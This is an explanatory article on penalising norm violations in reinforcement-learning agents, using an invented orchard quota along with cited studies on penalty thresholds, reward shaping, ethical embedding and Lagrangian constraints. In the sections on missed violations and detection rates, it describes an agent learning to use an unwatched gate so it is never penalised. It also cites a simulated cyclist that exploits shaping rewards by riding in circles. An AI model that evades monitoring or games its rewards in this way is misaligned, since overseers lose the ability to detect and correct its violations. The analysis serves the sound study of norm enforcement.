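# Penalising norm violations in learning agents: what negative rewards change and what they leave in place

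## What is a norm penalty, and in what sense is a learning agent selfish?

A norm penalty is an amount that a trainer subtracts from a learning agent's reward each time the agent breaks a rule. Changing the reward is a common way to make software that learns by trial and error follow rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews attempts to produce ethical behaviour in such agents and lists 22 papers that altered the reward function and eight that altered the policy.

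In this example, twelve agents share a simulated orchard. Each agent moves about on a grid and earns one point for every apple it picks. Apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and a patch stripped bare stays bare. A rule allows each agent eight apples per episode (one run of the simulation from start to reset), but nothing in the orchard prevents an agent from picking a ninth. The quota is invented for this example, but the orchard follows the game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* to study the overuse of fisheries, pastures and similar resources.

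### How an agent learns to harvest

The state of the orchard at each step consists of where the apples hang, where the agents stand, and how many apples each agent has taken. Each agent observes that state, often only the part around it, and chooses an action, such as stepping forward or turning. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does. After acting, it receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for an apple and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the policy over many episodes to maximise the total reward.

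Most of these methods give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. In an orchard, this discounting lowers the value of leaving fruit on the tree, because the benefit always comes later.

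Task reward is what an agent earns for its own goal, before any penalty. Individual return, written J, here means the plain sum of an agent's task reward over one episode. An agent that picks eleven apples has J = 11.

### The norm, the detector and the formula

A norm is a rule that forbids something an agent is physically able to do. The quota is a norm, but a wall around the orchard is not, because no agent can walk through it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this distinction. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop whose customers follow a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. Forbidden moves still work, so the newcomer cannot discover the rule by seeing which moves succeed. A red X marks the offender only after the move.

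A violation is one breach of the norm. To penalise violations, the trainer needs a detector, a procedure that examines each step and returns c, the number of violations in that step. Adding c over an episode gives the violation count C. For a quota, the detector is a simple counter. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses one in the survival game Craftax, where each unit of wood past a budget of eight counts as a violation.

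Violations of other norms are harder to detect. A driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and "safe" must itself be defined. For such rules, Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used a theorem prover to derive whether a given action in a given state is forbidden. For norms about language, such as "do not post deceptive product claims", researchers tend to use a language model as judge. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, compared their judge with a more expensive one. The two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents, and the cheaper judge missed violations more often than it flagged violations that had not occurred.

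Missed violations matter because the penalty applies only to what the detector registers. Singh and colleagues faced this problem with a norm against killing harmless animals in Craftax. The game's built-in achievement flags could have served as a detector, but a flag fires only once per type of creature per episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would receive the same penalty as an agent that killed one. The researchers instead counted deaths from changes in the game state.

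With a detector in place, the trainer replaces the task reward r at each step by the penalised reward

r′ = r − λc

where c is the number of violations at that step and λ, the penalty weight, is the amount that each violation costs. Suppose an agent picks eleven apples under the quota of eight. Then C = 3, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised rewards add up to 11 − 0.5 × 3 = 9.5, leaving discounting aside. Had it stopped at eight apples it would have collected 8. Overpicking still pays at this weight; at λ = 2 the total drops to 5 and it no longer does. How large λ must be depends on what the forbidden act earns.

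The same expression appears under several names. Li and colleagues write it with a sanction signal in place of c. Singh and colleagues use it in one of their four training methods, where λ rises while the average violation count exceeds a set budget and falls when the count drops below it.

### Selfishness as a property of the reward function

In this literature, a selfish agent is one whose task reward counts only its own gains. The word describes the objective the trainer wrote, not the agent's motives, feelings or behaviour.

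Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a collection of test environments, include a training method that turns selfishness into a matter of degree. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i learns from

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

At s = 1 the agent is selfish. At s = 1/n every apple counts the same to it, whoever picks it.

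The value of s can change whether an agent gains from picking an apple. Suppose a ninth apple comes from a thin patch of the orchard, and picking it prevents three more from growing later. The twelve agents would have shared those three evenly, so the picker gains 1 and loses 3/12 = 0.25. With s = 1, the pick is worth +0.75 to the picker, but with s = 1/12 it is worth (1 − 3)/12, or about −0.17. Only the reward function differs between the two cases.

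Two results show that an agent's conduct is not a reliable sign of whether it is selfish. When Perolat and colleagues put a single agent alone in a small orchard, it learned to harvest at a rate that let the apples grow back. Its reward counted only its own apples, but it also bore all the damage from overpicking. Patience does not make an agent considerate either. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in an apple-collecting game where each could knock the other out for a while. Agents that gave more weight to the future attacked more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, in apples collected without competition.

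### The social dilemma

A selfish reward becomes a problem for the group in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 3.

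Leibo and colleagues state the general conditions with four letters: R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and S for the "sucker" payoff of the cooperator who meets one. A game is a social dilemma in their sense if

- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and exploitation;
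- 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

This test is looser than the plain-words definition, since an agent can pass it out of fear alone, defecting only because it expects the other agent to defect.

Leibo and colleagues' main step was to extend the conditions to games with many moves, which they named sequential social dilemmas. This brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In an orchard, no single action is "cooperate" or "defect". Picking one apple matters little compared with habitually stripping trees, so the labels have to apply to policies. To test whether a game qualifies, they trained agents in different settings and sorted the resulting policies by how often they fired the beam that knocks a rival out. They then had aggressive and peaceful policies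 play each other in all pairings and entered the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. In the apple game, most of the tables that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The sorting needs a cut-off on a continuous scale, and a policy in the middle counts as neither cooperation nor defection.

The effect can be drastic with more players. Perolat and colleagues trained a group of selfish agents together in the large orchard. At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had become good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

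### Penalty, sanction and hard constraint

A penalty is one of three measures against overpicking that are easy to confuse. It is a term that the trainer writes into the reward, and it changes nothing in the orchard. The agent still has the ninth apple in its basket, and the other agents need not notice anything. A penalty can change the agent's policy only during training, because subtracting from the reward has no effect once the trainer freezes the policy.

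A sanction comes from another agent or an institution inside the environment. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, agents carry a "time-out beam" that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. The beam transfers no points, but the target loses the apples it could have picked in that time, and the shooter loses time aiming. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Because agents impose sanctions, innocent agents can also be hit. NormGym falls between a norm penalty and a sanction, since the community publicly marks the offender and the offender's reward also falls by λ.

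A hard constraint makes the forbidden act impossible. In the orchard, the simulation would ignore an agent's attempts to pick more apples once it held eight. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call this regimentation. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that regimentation leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who must speed in an emergency.

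Neufeld compared a penalty with a hard constraint in the same game, a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the norm forbids it. One agent learned from the score alone, and another learned from the score and a penalty for forbidden moves. In half the tests, a filter removed forbidden moves from the agent's options during play.

| Agent learned from | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
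|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Score and penalty | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Score and penalty | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The penalty cut violations to a sixth but did not end them. The filter ended them, but an agent that had learned without it played much worse once it was applied. Neufeld explains this with the example of a car that has to turn back because it detects that a road is private only on reaching it, when it could have planned another route from the start. Combining the penalty and the filter gave the best score and the most wins, and the only remaining violations were rare accidental collisions. The game is tiny, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the difference than as a measure of it.

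Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, describe a norm enforced through an agent's reward as a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. For norms that no gain should outweigh, they want the forbidden option removed. They limit this remedy to violations that someone can specify in advance, which is easier for an apple quota than for a ban on misleading people.

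### What a study should report

Judging a penalty takes at least three numbers: violations, individual return and group welfare.

An average violation count can hide differences in the worst episodes, so the spread across episodes should be reported with it. Singh and colleagues compared agents that had about the same average score but had learned by different methods. Comparing average violations against average return showed no difference between the methods. But in the worst tenth of episodes, agents trained to keep every episode within a budget of one violation averaged 1.04 violations, while agents trained with a fixed penalty weight and no budget averaged 2.20.

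Evaluations need to report individual return alongside the violation count, because an agent that never moves breaks no quota. NormGym's joint score therefore credits an episode only if the agent finishes its task without any violations. The return must also exclude the penalties, because otherwise it can fall as the penalty weight rises even when behaviour stays the same. The agent with eleven apples has J = 11 at every penalty weight, but its penalised total is 9.5 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 2.

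Group welfare is, in its simplest form, the sum or average of all agents' individual returns. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent's return was a poor guide to how the group was doing. They tracked the average return, how equally returns were distributed across agents, the average time at which agents collected their rewards, and the amount of time agents spent free of time-outs. These measures can move in opposite directions. After the collapse in their orchard, the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, while time-outs became more and more frequent. Agents were removing each other from the game, and with fewer of them picking at any moment, the apples had time to grow back.

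## How large must a penalty be before compliance pays?

An agent does better by complying with a norm once the penalties for breaking it exceed the reward gained from the violations. The penalised reward is a sum, so simple algebra gives this threshold.

Over an episode, a policy π collects an individual return J(π) and commits C(π) violations, so its penalised rewards add up to J(π) − λC(π). Where chance plays a part, J and C stand for averages over many episodes. A compliant policy commits no violations and keeps its whole return, J_compliant, at every penalty weight. It beats π when

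J_compliant > J(π) − λC(π)

and solving for λ gives

λ > (J(π) − J_compliant) / C(π)

The right-hand side is the extra return that π earns per violation.

The formula also applies if, instead of an apple quota, a rule closes one corner of the orchard so that its trees can recover, and each entry counts as a violation. An agent that stays out picks 10 apples, and an agent that goes in twice picks 14. The two violations yield 4 extra apples, or 2 each, so λ must exceed 2 to make staying out the better policy. At λ = 1, the agent that goes in totals 12 after penalties, which is still more than 10. At λ = 3, it totals only 8. At exactly 2 the policies tie, and a learning algorithm may settle on either.

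### The threshold over all policies

An agent in a real game can choose from far more than two policies. Suppose it can also enter the closed corner just once and collect 13 apples, because the first visit takes the fruit nearest the gate. That policy earns 3 extra apples for one violation. At λ = 2.5, staying out yields 10, entering twice yields 9 and entering once yields 10.5, so the best policy still breaks the norm (the next section covers behaviour at such intermediate weights). Full compliance needs λ above the largest ratio of extra apples to violations among all violating policies, which is now 3. The policy with the largest ratio need not be the one with the highest return.

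J_compliant must be the return of the best compliant policy. An agent that stands still all day also never trespasses, but using its return as J_compliant would give a ratio of 14/2 = 7 and a larger penalty than necessary.

The threshold can be much higher when violations happen by chance. Suppose the paths are slippery, and an agent that works along the edge of the closed corner picks half an apple more per episode than a cautious one but slides in once every hundred episodes. It averages 0.01 violations per episode, so its ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50. A weight of 4 deters every deliberate entry in the example, but it leaves this policy more profitable than the cautious one.

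The timing of the penalty also matters if the agent discounts future rewards. J and C then become discounted sums, and at γ = 0.99 a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the forbidden act must be about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains an explicit bound for a harsher setting, in which an unsafe state is a trap. The agent can never leave it and receives −K at every step from then on. The bound is

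K > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step, and H is the longest possible delay between a wrong move and the trap. The derivation compares extremes. A safe agent earns at least r_min for ever, while an agent that has made the wrong move earns at most r_max until the trap closes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.73 for 100 steps and about 151 for 500. The bound requires no search through policies, but it overshoots wherever a safe agent can do better than the lowest reward.

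### Missed violations and false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the detector catches every violation. If it catches each entry with probability one half, the trespasser who goes in twice loses λ on average instead of 2λ. Its average total becomes 14 − λ, which falls below 10 only when λ exceeds 4. In general, the threshold is the one for perfect detection divided by the detection rate, so a detector that catches one entry in ten would require λ > 20.

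This rule holds only if the agent cannot influence its chance of being caught. Suppose the closed corner has two gates and a camera watches one of them. If agents at first use both gates equally, the detector catches half of all entries, and λ = 5 looks sufficient. But an agent that learns to use only the unwatched gate is never penalised, whatever the penalty weight. The achievement flags that Singh and colleagues rejected as a detector have the same defect, since repeat kills would go unpenalised at any weight.

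False alarms weaken a penalty because they penalise compliant agents too. Suppose the camera now covers both gates and catches half of all entries, but also mistakenly flags a compliant agent near the fence once every two episodes. The average penalty per episode is then 0.5λ for complying and λ for trespassing, assuming trespassing brings no false alarms of its own. The difference of 0.5λ must outweigh the trespasser's 4 extra apples, so λ must exceed 8. With one false alarm per episode, the two penalties are equal, so no value of λ makes compliance the better choice.

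### Ethical embedding

Comparing policies one by one is practical only for problems about as small as the toy orchard. An agent with four actions in each of 50 states has about 10³⁰ policies, even if it never randomises. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) proved that, under one main condition, a large enough weight exists, and gave an algorithm that finds it. They call the procedure ethical embedding.

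The designer starts with a task reward, R₀, and an ethical reward in two parts. The normative part, R_N, is zero or negative and penalises violations. The evaluative part, R_E, is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. The two parts are kept separate so that an agent cannot count as ethical by doing many good deeds while ignoring the norms.

A policy is ethical, in their definition, if it achieves the highest possible value on R_N and also the highest possible value on R_E. It is ethical-optimal if, among all ethical policies, it earns the most task reward. The designer then merges everything into a single reward,

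R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

and looks for a weight w at which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. Without the evaluative part, and with R_N equal to −1 for each violation, w is the penalty weight λ.

The proof that such a weight exists has two steps. First, an unethical policy may earn more task reward than an ethical one, but its ethical value is lower, and both differences are fixed. Raising w gives the ethical difference more weight and leaves the task advantage unchanged, so above some finite threshold the unethical policy scores lower overall. Second, a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies, those that always choose the same action in the same state, so the designer can take the largest threshold among the unethical ones. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so above this weight an ethical one must be. Ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the best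 of them is the one that earns the most task reward.

All this requires that an ethical policy exists, a condition that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trace to the principle that "ought implies can". The condition can fail when the two parts of the ethical reward conflict. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses the example of a delivery robot on a narrow bridge, which should not push people into the river and should rescue anyone who has fallen in. If the robot can reach a drowning person in time only by pushing someone else off the bridge, no policy scores highest on both parts. The merged reward adds the two together, so a large enough reward for the rescue outweighs the penalty for the push.

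Neufeld avoids this conflict by dropping the evaluative part and keeping a single norm penalty. In a finite game, some policy then always achieves the best possible score on the norm, but that policy may still commit violations. If an episode starts with the agent inside the closed corner and every step there counts as a violation, even an enormous penalty can only make the agent leave by the quickest route. A weight can produce full compliance only if a policy without violations exists.

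### Computing the smallest weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a small grid game. Garbage blocks an agent's path to its goal, and another agent stands nearby. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, where it earns 20. Throwing the garbage at the other agent brings a normative reward of −10, and pushing it into a bin brings an evaluative reward of 10. Three policies are each optimal at some weight, and the table gives their discounted values from the start of the game.

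| Policy | Task reward | Normative part | Evaluative part | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Pushes the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The boundary at 0.24 is the same ratio as in the orchard, (4.67 − 2.27)/10. Since w multiplies a penalty of 10, this boundary corresponds to λ = 2.4 per violation. Getting the agent to use the bin takes a larger weight, (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7. The researchers set w to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agent learned to bin the garbage on its way to the goal.

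Even in this small game, the threshold depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. The task values in the table fit a discount factor of γ = 0.7, with three, four or five steps before the goal. At that discount factor, arriving one step sooner is worth 2.40 points. With γ = 0.99, it would be worth 1.16, and a weight of about 0.12 would be enough to protect the other agent.

To find the boundaries without listing every policy, the algorithm treats each policy's score as a straight line in w. The line starts at the policy's task value, and its slope is the policy's ethical value. At any weight, the optimal policy is the one whose line is highest, and the policies whose lines are highest somewhere form what mathematicians call a convex hull. The algorithm

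1. computes the part of the hull that belongs to positive weights;
2. picks out the policies on it with the highest ethical value;
3. solves for the weight above which those policies beat all others.

The penalty must outweigh the gain from a violation in every state, not only at the start. An agent already at the gate of the closed corner may gain more by entering than one at its starting position, so a penalty weight that deters an agent at the start may not deter one at the gate.

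Computing the hull takes the most computation. For a hull with n policies, it takes on the order of n log n times as much work as finding a single optimal policy by value iteration, a planning method that needs to know how the environment responds to every action. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the algorithm only on the garbage game and left more complex environments to future work. Their theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training may not reach. Dargasz points out that the guarantee holds only once the learned policy is close enough to the optimum.

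Neufeld tested a method that needs no weight because it keeps separate value estimates for the norm and the task. In each state, the agent first narrows its options to the actions with the best norm value, then picks the one with the best task value. No amount of task reward can outweigh a violation under this rule, so the designer has no threshold to compute. In the small Pac-Man game, this agent learned the same policy as the one with a weighted penalty and ate just as many ghosts, so removing the weight did not by itself produce full compliance.

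### Added rewards that leave the optimum alone

A norm penalty works by changing which policy is optimal. Some added rewards cannot change the optimal policy, however large they are. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified these rewards in a study of reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal.

Careless reward shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper describe a simulated cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so riding in circles earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away.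 It rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy of Ng and his co-authors is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A cyclist who earns 3 points for moving forward now loses them again by moving back. Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

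Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A norm penalty deters violations because the agent never gets the lost reward back. It would get it back if the penalty were rewritten as a potential. Let Φ be −λ times the number of times the agent has entered the closed corner so far, with no discounting. Each entry still lowers the agent's reward by λ, but the potential must return to zero when the episode ends, so on the last step the agent regains λ for every entry it has made. At λ = 5, the trespasser loses 10 points, recovers them at the end, and finishes with 14 against the compliant agent's 10.

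Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not of this form may change the optimal policy. It does not always do so. In the two-option orchard, a penalty of λ = 1 is not of this form either, but trespassing remains optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended their result and characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

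Shaping can speed up learning. Ng and his co-authors tested it on a grid where each step costs 1 point and each move has a one-in-five chance of going astray. Their potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the remaining cost, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that shaping substantially reduced learning time. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed why shaping has no lasting effect on the result. For Q-learning and related methods, adding shaping rewards is equivalent to starting the learner with the potential as its first guess of how good each state is. Experience then corrects the guess, though a bad one can slow learning, sometimes drastically.

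A designer can set λ above the threshold to make compliance optimal and add a potential to help the agent find the compliant policy sooner. The potential doesn't change the threshold, because it adds the same constant to both sides of the comparison.

### What the designer has to know

The threshold depends on the largest gain per violation, which the designer rarely knows in advance. Training an agent without a penalty and measuring its return and violations gives the gain per violation for one policy, which is only a lower limit for the threshold. In the orchard, such an agent would go in twice and gain 2 per violation, while the policy that goes in once gains 3.

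An upper limit on the penalty needed is easier to find if the game involves no chance. Every violating policy then commits at least one violation, so it is enough to set λ above the difference between the highest possible return and the best compliant return. If the orchard never yields more than 30 apples and the best compliant policy collects 10, any λ above 20 is enough. With several learning agents, the gain from violating also depends on how the others behave. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) covers this case, which a later section discusses.

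In theory, setting a penalty higher than necessary seems harmless. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied penalties for failure in control problems, such as keeping a robot from falling. They showed that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. They add that the minimum is often impossible to compute, which favours a generous margin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead aim for the smallest sufficient weight, which Dargasz explains as a way to interfere as little as possible with learning. The two positions are compatible because a larger penalty can leave the optimum unchanged but make it harder to learn.

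The detection rate has to be measured on the violations that a trained agent commits. A rate measured on random behaviour will be too high if training steers the agent towards the unwatched gate. Estimating the detection rate also requires a second, more reliable detector for at least a sample of episodes, because the first detector's records don't include the violations it misses.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the task reward. Singh and colleagues deduct 10 points per violation in Craftax, but the same deduction would do little in Neufeld's Pac-Man game, where eating the ghost earns 200. If each apple in the orchard earned 10 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 2 to 20. Some training software also limits the reward at each step to between −1 and 1 to stabilise learning. If a designer sets λ = 4 in such a system, the trespasser loses only 1 point per entry and still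 earns 14 − 2 = 12 points, more than the 10 for complying.

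## How do compliance and individual return change as the penalty weight rises?

As the penalty weight rises, the best policy breaks the norm less often and earns less task reward, but both change in jumps. In the orchard with two options, the agent enters the closed corner twice at every weight below 2 and stays out at every weight above it. Partial compliance, meaning some violations but fewer than without a penalty, requires an option between these two. Even if one exists, it may not be the best choice at any weight.

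As long as the agent finds the best policy, neither violations nor return can increase with the weight. Let policy A be the best at a weight λ₁ and policy B the best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

J(A) − λ₁C(A) ≥ J(B) − λ₁C(B)

J(B) − λ₂C(B) ≥ J(A) − λ₂C(A)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the returns gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C(A) − C(B)) ≥ 0, so B commits no more violations than A. The first inequality then implies that B's return is no higher than A's.

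### One visit or two

Partial compliance is possible because a single entry yields 13 apples, but a different layout can rule it out. If the agent spends most of its first visit finding the trees, one entry brings the total to only 11. The table compares the two cases after penalties.

| Penalty weight λ | No entry | One entry, 13 apples | One entry, 11 apples | Two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
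| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

When one entry yields 13 apples, the best policy moves from two violations to one at λ = 1 and from one to none at λ = 3. Individual return falls from 14 to 13 and then to 10. When one entry yields 11 apples, the best policy moves directly from two violations to none at λ = 2, and return falls from 14 to 10. A single entry is never best in this second case, because any weight low enough to make the first entry worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile.

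The difference comes from how much each entry adds. With 13 apples, the first entry adds 3 and the second adds 1, so the agent drops the second entry first as the penalty rises. With 11 apples, the first entry adds 1 and the second adds 3, so the agent does best to enter twice or not at all.

Between jumps, changing the weight has no effect. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent in six small grid worlds where it could smash vats, some of them on its way to a goal. They penalised damage to the environment, not breaches of a rule, and rewarded the agent for helping others trapped in the vats. When they raised both weights together from 1 to 20, the results barely changed in most of the worlds. A weight of 1 was sometimes too small to stop the agent from smashing a vat to reach the goal sooner.

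### The convex hull

No penalty weight λ makes the single entry with 11 apples the best option, as a graph shows. With violations on the horizontal axis and apples on the vertical axis, the options are the points (0, 10), (1, 11) and (2, 14). All points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the best option at that weight is the last one the line touches as it slides upwards. The line joining (0, 10) and (2, 14) passes through (1, 12), one apple above the single entry, so a sliding line of any slope touches at least one of the other two options after the single entry. If the single entry yielded 13 apples, it would lie above the joining line and be the best option for weights between 1 and 3.

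The convex hull from ethical embedding consists of the points that a sliding line can touch last, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) also draws it as points. The hull can leave out reasonable compromises, such as the single entry. That option is Pareto-optimal because neither of the other two yields at least 11 apples with one violation or fewer, so no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in the other. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, in which linear weights fail to find all the Pareto-optimal choices among fixed options.

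Randomising fills the gap on average. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to stay out or enter twice averages 12 apples and one violation, which beats the 11 apples from entering once. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the more general result that when the agent may use any stationary policy, including randomised ones, the attainable averages form a convex set and linear weights suffice.

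Still, no penalty weight makes the coin toss better than every other option. At λ = 2, staying out and entering twice both total 10, so every mixture of them does too, and training may settle on any of them. At any other weight, one of the pure options has the highest total. The coin toss also produces two violations in half of the episodes, which matters if the norm is meant to hold in every episode.

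The same difficulty arises when behaviour varies smoothly. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, uses a problem with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, but minimising cos x + c sin x never produces it, whatever the penalty weight c. For c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is at x = 0, which complies but makes no progress on the task.

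### Finding a weight by trial

Designers who do not know the trade-off curve usually train agents at several weights and compare the results. Evenly spaced weights can waste much of that effort. If ten agents were trained in the orchard with the 13-apple option, at λ = 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, one would enter twice, two would enter once and seven would stay out. *SURF* (2026) describes the general problem that equal steps in the weight do not produce equal steps along the trade-off curve, because the best policy shifts quickly at some weights and slowly at others.

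A sweep also needs a rule for choosing among its results. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The upper bound was the largest weight up to which average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. Among the weights up to that bound that did not clearly reduce return, the one with the fewest violations was selected. This rule favours return, since it accepts only compliance that reduces return little. In CarGoal, a simulated driving task, no weight met the 75% condition, so 0.3 was used because it came closest.

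Testing each penalty weight takes a full training run. When Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment in which a neural network had to work without at least half of its connections, they needed seven runs to find a suitable penalty, two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down. They add that a weight gives little indication of the behaviour it will produce. A penalty weight of 2.4 cannot be checked the way a limit of eight apples can, and a designer who lowers the weight relaxes the norm in a way that can be mistaken for routine tuning.

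### Lagrangian constraints

A Lagrangian constraint replaces the hand-picked weight with a budget d, the average number of violations per episode that the designer will accept. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective as

L = J − λ(C − d)

The agent adjusts its policy to increase L, while the training program adjusts λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. If the agent exceeds the budget, λ rises. If it stays below the budget, λ falls, but never below zero.

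In the orchard with the 13-apple option and a budget of one violation, the agent enters twice when λ = 0. This exceeds the budget by one, so λ rises. Just above λ = 1, the agent switches to one entry, which meets the budget exactly, so λ stops changing.

With the 11-apple option, λ rises to just above 2, where the agent stops entering at all. This puts the agent under budget, so λ falls below 2 and the agent makes both entries again. Violations average about one per episode over a long stretch of training, but the agent's final behaviour depends on when training stops. Ramirez and colleagues report that the basic method also fails to converge on their cosine problem. With a controller that damps the changes in λ, the method found the right x at every limit they tested.

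Damping adds settings that the designer has to tune, but Ramirez and colleagues found a step size easier to choose than a penalty. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude; 14 left the average at 54% or less, and six raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. The researchers concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The task also did not involve reinforcement learning, where an agent's violations have to be estimated from a limited number of episodes.

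Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) stress in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that results depend crucially on λ, called the multiplier in these methods. It is usually updated automatically. If the budget is impossible to meet, the update fails because λ keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues treat this continued growth as a useful warning that the agent may be unable to satisfy the constraint.

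They consider a fixed penalty a more natural choice than a constraint when a designer wants to discourage some behaviour but has no limit in mind.

### The Craftax experiments

Singh and colleagues compared fixed penalties, a weight sweep, a Lagrangian constraint and a budget for each episode in Craftax. They defined three dilemmas:

- No Killing forbids killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
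- Sustainability is the norm with the budget of eight units of wood.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

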